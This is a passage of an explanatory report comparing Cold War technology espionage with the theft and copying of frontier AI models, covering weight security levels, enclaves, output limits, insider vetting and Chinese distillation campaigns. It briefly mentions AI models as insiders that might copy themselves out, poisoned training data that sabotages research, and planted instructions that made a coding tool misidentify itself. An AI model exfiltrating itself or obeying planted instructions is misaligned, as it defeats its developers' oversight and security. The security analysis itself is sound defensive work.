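Espionage also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. A typical increase in the flow of information was associated with a fall in patent applications of about half the East German average. Patents are a poor measure of useful research in a planned economy, and in this data they had no clear effect on East German productivity, so the immediate loss may have been small. But a country that stops doing its own research has to keep relying on espionage for new technology. The technology news site OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as telling *Science* magazine that espionage is "a way to keep up" and not "a strategy to become a world leader".

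*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The study's working paper put East German productivity at about 35 percent of West Germany's in 1989, so a 13.3 percent reduction would leave it at about 30 percent. Espionage helped noticeably, but East Germany remained far behind. The figure is sensitive to the method, since the working paper's estimate amounts to a fall of only about 6 percent.

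### Zatlin's doubts about the Stasi

Zatlin argues that the Stasi does not deserve its reputation. He follows Gerhardt Ronneberger, an electronics trade official and one of its best buyers of forbidden technology. Ronneberger arranged the Toshiba deal and once had a West German businessman fly an American laser-guided navigation system into East Germany. He also paid 30 to 80 percent above the normal price for embargoed goods. In 1984 a camper van carrying one of his deliveries caught fire, destroying about 250,000 marks' worth of silicon. His office leaked, and the Stasi watched him for years because it suspected he worked for the West. In Zatlin's view even his successes did not matter, because industry could not use what he acquired well enough to narrow the gap with the West.

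About two-thirds of the information the economists could assign to a sector concerned computers and electronics, yet West German productivity in that sector rose from about 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. The economists estimate in their working paper that it would have reached 6.6 times without espionage. Zatlin is right that spying did not close the gap, but probably wrong that it made no difference. His case is also based largely on one agent and one very demanding industry, while the economists measured the effect across 16 industries.

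Whether the effort was worth its cost is harder to judge. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the East German economy gained about 7.3 billion West German marks from it in 1988. The foreign intelligence service's yearly operating budget was about 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. Comparing these figures overstates the return, because the budget excludes what East Germany spent on trying to use the information, including most of the 14 billion marks for microelectronics.

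*The Seductions of Snooping*, by Elizabeth Gudrais, reports that Macrakis concluded that the spying was mostly futile as a way to overtake the West and that East Germany should have invested in its own innovation. The economists' calculation can't test that conclusion, because it allows for somewhat more patenting without espionage but not for a government that had put its money and best engineers into research instead.

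### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb shows what a country can do with stolen information when its scientists and engineers are able to use it. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949.

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet bomb project, had excellent scientists. They understood Fuchs's material well enough to check it, and they repeated many of the calculations and experiments because they could not be sure it was genuine. They were also working on a better design of their own, and in 1951 they tested a bomb that weighed about half as much as their copy of the American one and was roughly twice as powerful. Soviet chipmakers, by contrast, were still copying American designs in the 1980s.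 The bomb was also easier to reproduce in one respect, because the state needed a small number of bombs at almost any price, whereas it needed millions of cheap, identical chips.

Fuchs could not supply the uranium that a reactor turns into plutonium for a bomb, and the Soviet Union had very little of it at the end of the war. In 1945 a Soviet team found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov later said had saved about a year. The first Soviet production reactor needed about 150 tons of uranium and did not start up until June 1948, so even a finished bomb design would have had to wait until then.

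The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence on the American one, which implies that the intelligence saved about two or three years. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had estimated the saving at 18 months or more. Both figures are counterfactual judgements. The uranium shortage is a reason to prefer the lower end of the range, but the intelligence also helped Soviet scientists choose how to produce plutonium, so it may have saved time on the reactor too.

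### What a thief would have to absorb today

Someone who steals an AI model's weights can skip much of the work that East Germany's chipmakers failed at, because copying a file requires no clean room and produces no faulty batches. Training a better model, however, is much closer to what the Soviet bloc found hard.

| Stage | Copying a Western chip | Running stolen weights | Building the next model |
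|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain | A few samples | One file | Weights, training data and methods |
| Understand | How the parts connect and how to make them | How to load and run the file | Why the training worked |
| Find tools and materials | Chipmaking machines and pure silicon | AI chips, electricity and software | Many more AI chips, and suitable data |
| Produce reliably | Difficult in quantity | Exact copies at almost no cost | A long training run that can fail |
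| Spread | Supply factories and persuade them to change | Enough compute for every user | The same |

A shortage of chips would limit what a country could do with stolen weights, much as a shortage of uranium limited the Soviet bomb project. The country would have to choose who got to run the model, and its ministries and companies might compete for the chips as Soviet ones did for IBM computers.

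Weights are less useful for building the next model. They hold the result of training, but not the data, the software or the lessons from failed experiments. Those are part of the developer's algorithmic insights, which a thief would have to steal separately or work out. A country that only copied finished models would have to wait for each new one, as the Ryad designers waited for each new IBM machine. But unlike a stolen computer of the 1970s, a capable AI model can write software and explain technical papers, so it could help the thief with some of the research.

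The East German results suggest that the number of stolen files is a poor measure of the damage. Most of the Stasi's information had no measurable effect, and a company that lost thousands of routine documents might suffer less than one that lost a single account of how it trained its best model. The results also suggest that such an account would most help a rival close behind, because its researchers could apply it at once.

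### Soviet and Chinese absorption

China is much closer behind the United States than the Soviet Union was. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union fell behind because its economy could not absorb, spread or commercialise foreign technology, not because it failed to obtain it. They expect today's controls to leak as CoCom's did, but they think China can do more with what gets through. They say Chinese companies are getting banned technology, using it well and developing it further. Their leading example is the telecommunications company Huawei. After the United States cut it off from American chips and software, Huawei moved into new products, developed its own operating system and, in their view, came back stronger.

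Huawei is one unusually capable company that had strong state support. Lind and Mastanduno also cite reports that export controls have left Chinese chipmakers short of equipment and producing too many unusable chips. East Germany failed at the same stage, though China is failing at a far more advanced level and has many more customers to pay for improvement. Their broader point about absorption still seems right. A Chinese company that makes good use of foreign technology can sell more and hire more engineers, while a Soviet factory manager had little to gain from changing how his factory worked.

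Foreign specialists can supply the practical experience that a sample or a document leaves out, but the Soviet Union attracted very few of them. Galeev and Sastry cite two rare exceptions, the American engineers Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, who defected and helped Soviet computing. China, by contrast, has recruited from the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

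China does share one Soviet weakness, in that its companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips inefficiently, though the central government is trying to coordinate them better. Glitz and Meyersson thought stolen information might raise productivity in today's China much as it had in East Germany. Their results suggest a larger gain for China, because espionage helped most where the technology gap was small. China would probably get more from leaked training methods than the Soviet Union would have. Its skill at absorbing technology would add much less to the value of stolen weights, since almost any country with enough compute could run them.

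## Protecting model weights from theft

Since thieves need to learn so little to use stolen weights, the companies that develop frontier models have to prevent the theft itself. Weights are hard to guard mostly because the companies also have to use them. A company that encrypted its weights and locked them in a vault it opened once a year couldn't sell or study the model, because chips have to read the weights every time the model produces an answer.

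### Where weights sit and who needs them

During training, thousands of chips hold the weights in memory and update them, constantly exchanging data. The training software also saves full copies at intervals so a hardware fault doesn't destroy months of work. When training ends, engineers load more copies onto servers, some for the company's staff and others for customers. A company with customers around the world may run the same model in many data centres.

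Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* reports that RAND's researchers identified at least five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public use over the internet, and installation on a customer's own premises. A developer probably has the least control in the last case, because another organisation runs the building and the machines.

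Most people who use a model only send it questions, so few need access to the weights. But some researchers have to adjust the weights or examine how they work, and engineers have to maintain the machines that hold them. Those machines also run operating systems, monitoring tools and the chips' built-in software, and an attacker who controls any of these may be able to reach the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a set of security requirements for AI companies, also counts AI models as possible insiders, since a model with access to a company's systems might try to copy itself out.

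### RAND's attackers and security levels

Companies and officials take their terms for weight security from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report sorts 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach the weights, into nine classes. *Picking AI’s Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, first lists running unauthorised code and misusing existing credentials such as passwords. Attackers can also break into buildings, tamper with supplies or recruit staff.

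For each vector, the RAND researchers estimated how feasible it would be for five grades of attacker. Their five security levels match those grades.

| Level | Attackers a company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and other capable groups without state backing |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
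| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Thiergart and colleagues describe top-level attackers as equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge. These attackers could spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, with help from their government.

A company reaches a security level only by defending against every kind of attack that attackers at that level might try. A company with excellent network security could still lose its weights to an engineer who carries them out on a drive. The levels are also based on expert judgement, as the Bucy task force's ranking of channels was, so people can disagree about which level a company has reached.

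### Fewer copies and encryption inside the chip

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies on fewer machines. Under the draft standard, the weights of the most sensitive models would stay in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only the software they need, each housed in a single building. Researchers elsewhere on the company's secure network could send a model questions and get answers, but they could not open the file containing its weights. Staff would have to test every program and approve it with a digital signature before it ran in an enclave, so nobody could write and run code there interactively. The secure network would have no connection to the internet.

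Encryption protects a file on a drive or in transit, but chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing is a way to keep the decrypted weights inside the chip. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses this key to prove its identity and what software it is running. The owner of the weights sends them in encrypted form only after checking this proof. The chip then blocks the host computer from its memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation and encrypts the results before they leave. Someone who had taken over the host computer would find only encrypted data.

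Chips on sale today don't do all of this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the host's main processor for some of these safeguards, and that commercial chipmakers don't design these protections to withstand physical attack. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

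### Limiting outgoing data

Another defence uses the size of the file. Answers in text take up very little space and weights take up a lot, so a company can let answers out of an enclave through a connection too slow to carry the weights in any reasonable time. The time needed to copy a model is:

Seconds = number of weights × bytes per weight × 8 ÷ bits per second

A model with one trillion weights (also called parameters), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring it out takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 93 days at one megabit (a million bits) per second. The last column of the table shows how much text could leave at the same speed, assuming four bytes per token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step.

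| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Tokens of text per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 31 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3.1 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 310,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 31,000 |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 3,100 |

At one megabit per second, a model could serve about 600 conversations at once, at 50 tokens a second each. That might be enough for a research team, but not for a public service with millions of users. The 93 days a theft would take happen to match the gap Raschka found between the best open-weight model and a closed one. A thief who started on the day of a model's release might finish around when an equally good model became free to download.

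The real delay could be shorter or longer. Storing each weight in half a byte, which usually makes a model somewhat worse, would halve the time. If two enclaves held the same model, a thief with access to both could copy half of it from each and halve the time again. But a thief who used the whole connection would crowd out the company's own traffic and probably attract attention. Using only a tenth of a one-megabit connection, the thief would need two and a half years.

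The draft standard calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that the limit would hold even if an attacker controlled the software and nobody noticed. This is valuable because defenders may take years to notice a theft, as the West took years to notice the Soviet collection programme. Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to set its own limit according to the size of its models and the threats it expects. They also suggest reducing the amount of data that has to leave, for example by removing a model's working notes from its answers.

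A data limit can't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. It also does little to protect a description of training methods, which may fill only a few pages. A separate study by RAND found such algorithmic insights harder to protect than weights.

### Staff and suppliers

The draft standard would also restrict who could get near the machines. Companies would sort their jobs into five levels of sensitivity, and only staff cleared for the highest could enter the most secure areas without an escort. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights would need two people's approval, so that a dishonest employee could not act alone.

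Applicants would fill in a form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company would repeat its checks every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and every 13 months for the most sensitive. People in sensitive jobs would also have to report foreign contacts and travel, and those with the most access would accept restrictions on their later employment.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether this is enough and suggest that companies may need the government's help. A private company can use only the records the law lets it see, and privacy rules in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor its staff. Government vetting has also failed. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI each spied for Moscow for years. Two-person rules are useful partly because they don't depend on judging any one person's loyalty correctly,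 although a foreign service could still recruit both people.

An attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture could bypass nearly every other defence. The CIA exploited the same weakness when it supplied altered chips to Soviet collectors. The draft standard would have companies test samples of their AI chips before accepting them, inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays, and buy from approved manufacturers. Every encrypted link between buildings would pass through two devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one maker's product would not expose the data.

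Companies would screen incoming data as well, because someone could plant material in it that makes a model misbehave or sabotage research. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing method reliably detects such material prepared by a sophisticated attacker.

### The SL5 Standard and its timetable

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, published the draft standard in March 2026. It sets out 43 controls in ten groups, as additions to a US government catalogue of security measures. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the contributors, but don't necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so.

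This first version concentrates on the measures that take years to prepare:

- **Buildings.** The secure areas need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Much of this is hard to add to a data centre that is already full of machines.
- **Chips.** Manufacturers have to include the security features before they finish a chip's design. A company that asks for them once the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation.
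- **Staff.** A company needs investigators, monitoring systems and legal advice before it can clear enough people to run an enclave around the clock.

A company that waited for a serious theft before starting would therefore remain exposed for years.

Even the target date may be too late, because the standard is mainly for companies whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves, and OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, predicts that on the present path companies will probably not reach level 5 before AI can automate AI research. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, proposes a national programme to speed up work on hardware, software, staff and buildings.

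The design would also prevent a company from selling access to a level 5 model over the internet, because the secure network has no outside connections. The company could still use the model for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, once models can automate research, companies will gain more from using them internally than from selling access. Until then, a company would have to give up revenue from any model it protected this way.

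### What companies say and what outsiders find

Outsiders have criticised AI companies' security for years. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, interviewed insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers. It told The Washington Times (2024) that various assessments of security were "totally untethered to reality". The firm would not say which companies had which problems, to protect its sources.

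In December 2026 the Financial Times, relying on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about AI, and that the government should require them to do more.

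Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since outsiders can't see many defences. But in a risk report that August, Anthropic had said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It treated sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. Anthropic and its critics therefore agree that it hasn't reached level 5, though they may disagree about level 3.

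No comparable rating of Google DeepMind seems to be public. Anthropic's statement about frontier developers would include Google DeepMind, but a competitor's general remark is weak evidence about what Google has built.

AI companies have been tightening security against spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and enclosed areas in its offices. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats from its own employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit the Superintelligence Lab's building. These measures show that the companies take spying seriously, but not how well the measures would stop it.

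Tests by outsiders are more informative. In September 2026 CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) says the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. Access to some of a company's systems does not necessarily give access to its weights. Still, a break-in by such a small team suggests that AI is making skilled attacks easier, so RAND's 2024 estimates of what each grade of attacker can do could be too low.

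### Linwei Ding and the insider threat

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. The best-documented insider case at an AI company involves research documents rather than weights.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. He uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account and was still working at Google in December 2023, 19 months after he began taking them. In 2023 he also founded Zhisuan, a Chinese company that proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said documents showed plans to copy and improve Google's large-scale computing platform for use in China (Business Today, 2026).

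In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, as announced in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the trade secret convictions. He found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and ruled that the evidence did not prove Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government.

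On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today gives his fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing against his conviction.

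The judge's description of the theft reflects poorly on Google's security at the time. A disorganised amateur took documents for almost a year, and a trained agent would presumably have been harder to catch. The case is weaker evidence about how easily weights could be stolen, because a file of a terabyte or more is more conspicuous than a few thousand pages, and companies may guard it more closely.

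Prosecution also looks like a weak deterrent. As in the Bruchhausen case, the government proved what the defendant had taken or shipped but could not sustain its most serious charges. An agent with a foreign government's help could leave the country before anyone noticed the theft. Companies therefore have to catch such agents before or soon after hiring them. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so.

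### What stronger security would cost

Nobody seems to have published a reliable price for level 5, and the draft standard doesn't include one. A company that already builds large data centres might lose more from slower research than it spends on shielded buildings and extra guards. Programmers would wait for colleagues to test and sign their code before it could run in an enclave. They would work without phones or wireless devices, and some tasks that now need one person would need two.

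Training across several sites would be harder still. Enclaves in different buildings could not connect directly by network, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model at several sites. They suggest that couriers could bring the sites' results together once a day, but call this workaround speculative.

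If security slowed a company's research by 10 percent, after a year it would be about five weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. That delay could be worthwhile if it prevented the theft of a model months ahead of anything a rival had. But the company would bear the whole delay, while much of the benefit would go to its country and even to its competitors. If it alone adopted strict security, it might fall behind them. This is a good argument for Neuberger's view that governments should set requirements, since a rule for everyone would remove much of that disadvantage.

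### Whether any company can withstand a determined state

Some people doubt that any company could stop a powerful state that made stealing its weights a priority. The attacker can try many routes and needs only one to work. Suppose a company has a 98 percent chance of blocking each of the 38 attack vectors RAND identified, and a state tries them all. If the results are independent, the company has a 46 percent chance (0.98³⁸) of blocking every one.

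If an attacker has to get past three independent barriers on the same route and has a 20 percent chance at each, the chance of passing all three is less than 1 percent. The protection from using several barriers therefore depends largely on whether they fail independently. One corrupt administrator or a flaw in a widely used chip could defeat several at once, so the draft standard asks for two-person approval and equipment from different suppliers.

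The doubters are probably right for now about models that customers reach over the internet. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND considered current methods unlikely to secure complex future models that had to interact with the internet. An isolated enclave with a strict data limit should be much harder to steal from, but nobody has yet shown that a company can run one at the scale of frontier AI. Even Thiergart and colleagues claim only that level 5 could "plausibly" stop the most capable attackers.

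Security that eventually fails can still be worthwhile. Soviet collectors bought goods where that was easier than spying, and a state that found weights hard to steal might likewise train its own models or copy what it could from public ones. Weights go out of date quickly, but this protects them less than it seems to, because a state that spent three years getting inside a company could take whatever model the company was running by then, and perhaps the models that followed.

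## Copying a model's abilities without taking its weights

A government that can't steal a model's weights may still be able to reproduce much of what the model does. Its companies can train their own models on the stronger model's answers, learn the methods its developers used, or download a published model that is almost as good. Parts of each approach are legal, as was much of Soviet technology collection.

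### How answers become training data

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains a weaker "student" model on them. Training adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce the same tokens. Someone with the teacher's weights could also copy the probability the teacher gave to every other possible token, but a customer usually sees only the text.

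Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents and other records on the practice. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes one example from that review, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said the method let a team short of compute get repeated use from one expensive query.

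*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes other, less obvious ways developers use the teacher. They ask it to remove errors and duplicates from their training data. They try to make it reveal its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many American companies hide to prevent such copying. They also have it grade the student's own attempts at hard problems, so that the student learns which approaches work. Some of these problems, such as converting a large program into another programming language, need an expert grader to judge whether the student succeeded.

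The student gains most in the skills its developer chose to ask about. It doesn't get the teacher's full range of abilities, and its developer still needs chips to train and run it. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities but sell for less, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, as happened to the Soviet designers who copied IBM. Grading loosens this limit somewhat, because a student that learns from its own graded attempts may find solutions the teacher never wrote down.

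Distillation is cheap compared with the research it replaces. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, for example, ten billion tokens of a model's answers would cost $250,000. The table applies the same price to some estimates that CNAS cites.

| Amount of text | Tokens | Cost at $25 per million |
|---|---|---|
| All the examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 model (Epoch AI's estimate) | 6.4 billion | $160,000 |
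| The illustration above | 10 billion | $250,000 |
| Three Chinese companies' exchanges with Claude, low estimate | 150 billion | $3.75 million |
| The same exchanges, high estimate | 400 billion | $10 million |

These sums count every token as part of an answer, although tokens in questions cost less, and they exclude the cost of the staff and chips needed to use the data. Even so, the largest sum is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a frontier training run can cost.

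### Why the traffic looks like ordinary use

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any business might send such a prompt, and Anthropic recognised a campaign only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

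Spreading the work over many accounts hides it well. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington think tank, gives Anthropic's later figures for Alibaba. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily make.

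The companies mostly buy access through resellers, whose accounts also carry requests from unrelated customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed. A distiller can also split its questions among the developer and the cloud companies that offer the same model, so that each sees only part of the campaign. Amazon's cloud business promises customers not to share their questions and answers with the model's developer. That is reasonable for honest customers, but it means Anthropic may see little or nothing of a campaign there.

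These resellers do much the same job as Cold War diverters, but they only pass on text and don't have to move crates past customs officers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points to a route that is even harder to stop, in which a developer buys records of conversations that other people have already had with a model. The original customer may have followed every rule.

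### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the most detailed official accusation so far in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It says that since at least late 2024 DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, over millions of requests, from American models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

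The agencies described a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations", which get around American companies' regional restrictions and hide users' identities. The Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another. MiniMax planted instructions meant to make Anthropic's coding tool treat itself as a MiniMax product.

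The agencies' most important claim was that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, not a supplement to it. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak support, because a large, well-organised programme can contribute only part of the progress of whoever runs it, as the Soviet Union's did for years.

Some details in the agencies' account are also doubtful. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the two American models didn't come out until that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the American models would still have come out after the period they gave. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes one that OpenAI publishes for anyone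 to download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's records support. Anthropic used internet addresses, payment methods and other request data to trace accounts, in some cases to particular researchers or senior staff.

The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Awareness would still be very different from the Soviet VPK's system of ordering each item. According to AsiaOne, Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry but don't tell companies to distil American models.

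The agencies recommended that American companies share information about suspicious accounts and watch for new ones that immediately use their full allowance. They also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. The CIA used the same approach in the 1980s when it supplied faulty chips to Soviet collectors. It may work less well against distillation, because the agencies reported that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Companies could also end up giving worse answers to honest customers they wrongly suspected.

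### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Distillation is a standard technique and is not in itself illegal. American companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and OpenAI sells tools that help customers do so. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids customers to train competing systems without its consent. Breaking those terms is not obviously theft. The Bruchhausen fraud case failed on appeal because the manufacturers had lost no property, and an AI company that has been paid in full might face a similar difficulty. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would direct the US government to identify and punish unauthorised distillation.

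American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. The same official said Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters in November that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

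Both sides have an interest in having their own version believed. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told Congress in April 2026 that the campaigns were serious but that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. He also said that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese laboratories' published work.

Training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, would settle much of this. CNAS points out that outside analysts have neither the model nor the data, and that a test at full scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The pattern of existing results doesn't settle it either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, which could be because they learned programming from American models or because Chinese companies concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

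CNAS nonetheless considers the evidence strong enough to act on, partly because competitive Chinese companies would be unlikely to keep investing in something that didn't work. This is a fair reason to think distillation helps, but it is little evidence of how much.

Two reports from the autumn of 2026 use much the same evidence but differ in how confident they are. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. They found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The evidence they gathered themselves came mostly from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. These companies use Chinese models, so their records can show why American businesses choose such models, but not how Chinese developers trained them.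 On extraction, the committees relied on federal investigations (including the September advisory), talks with American AI developers, and classified briefings that outsiders can't check.

SCSP published the figures company by company and warned that they were allegations by the provider, which nobody had independently verified.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
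|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, computer use |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |

The figures cover different periods and only the campaigns that Anthropic detected, so they aren't a reliable ranking of the companies. Still, DeepSeek, which did more than any of the others to convince people that China was catching up, accounts for under 1 percent of these exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, they would total roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens. That is enough to matter for fine-tuning but tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training.

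SCSP also acknowledged real Chinese engineering gains and said that the cause of the narrowing gap between the two countries' models can't be inferred from the narrowing itself. Its caution fits the public evidence better than the committees' finding does. The two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, since both rely heavily on disclosures by American companies and agencies. The evidence clearly shows large, deliberate and concealed distillation. That is enough to call distillation "an important factor", but not to determine whether it was the main one.

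### Know-how that people carry

A rival that learned how an American company trained its model could copy the model's abilities without using its answers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report on how companies might protect such knowledge (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), identified 44 attack vectors, most of them carried over from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones include overhearing or watching researchers at work, drawing information out of them in conversation, and learning from former employees.

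An insight can be much smaller than a weight file. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was simple enough to give away in a conversation at a party. Insights also exist in many places at once, so a company has far more to guard than one file.

The study defines five insight security levels, for the same five grades of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each level adds to the measures in the levels below it.

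| Level | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|
| 1 | Software that watches key computers for intrusions |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it |
| 3 | Formal compartments with codewords, and no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Encryption between compartments, travel rules, and compulsory holidays to expose irregularities |
| 5 | No remote work, no staff in more than one top compartment, and housing on site |

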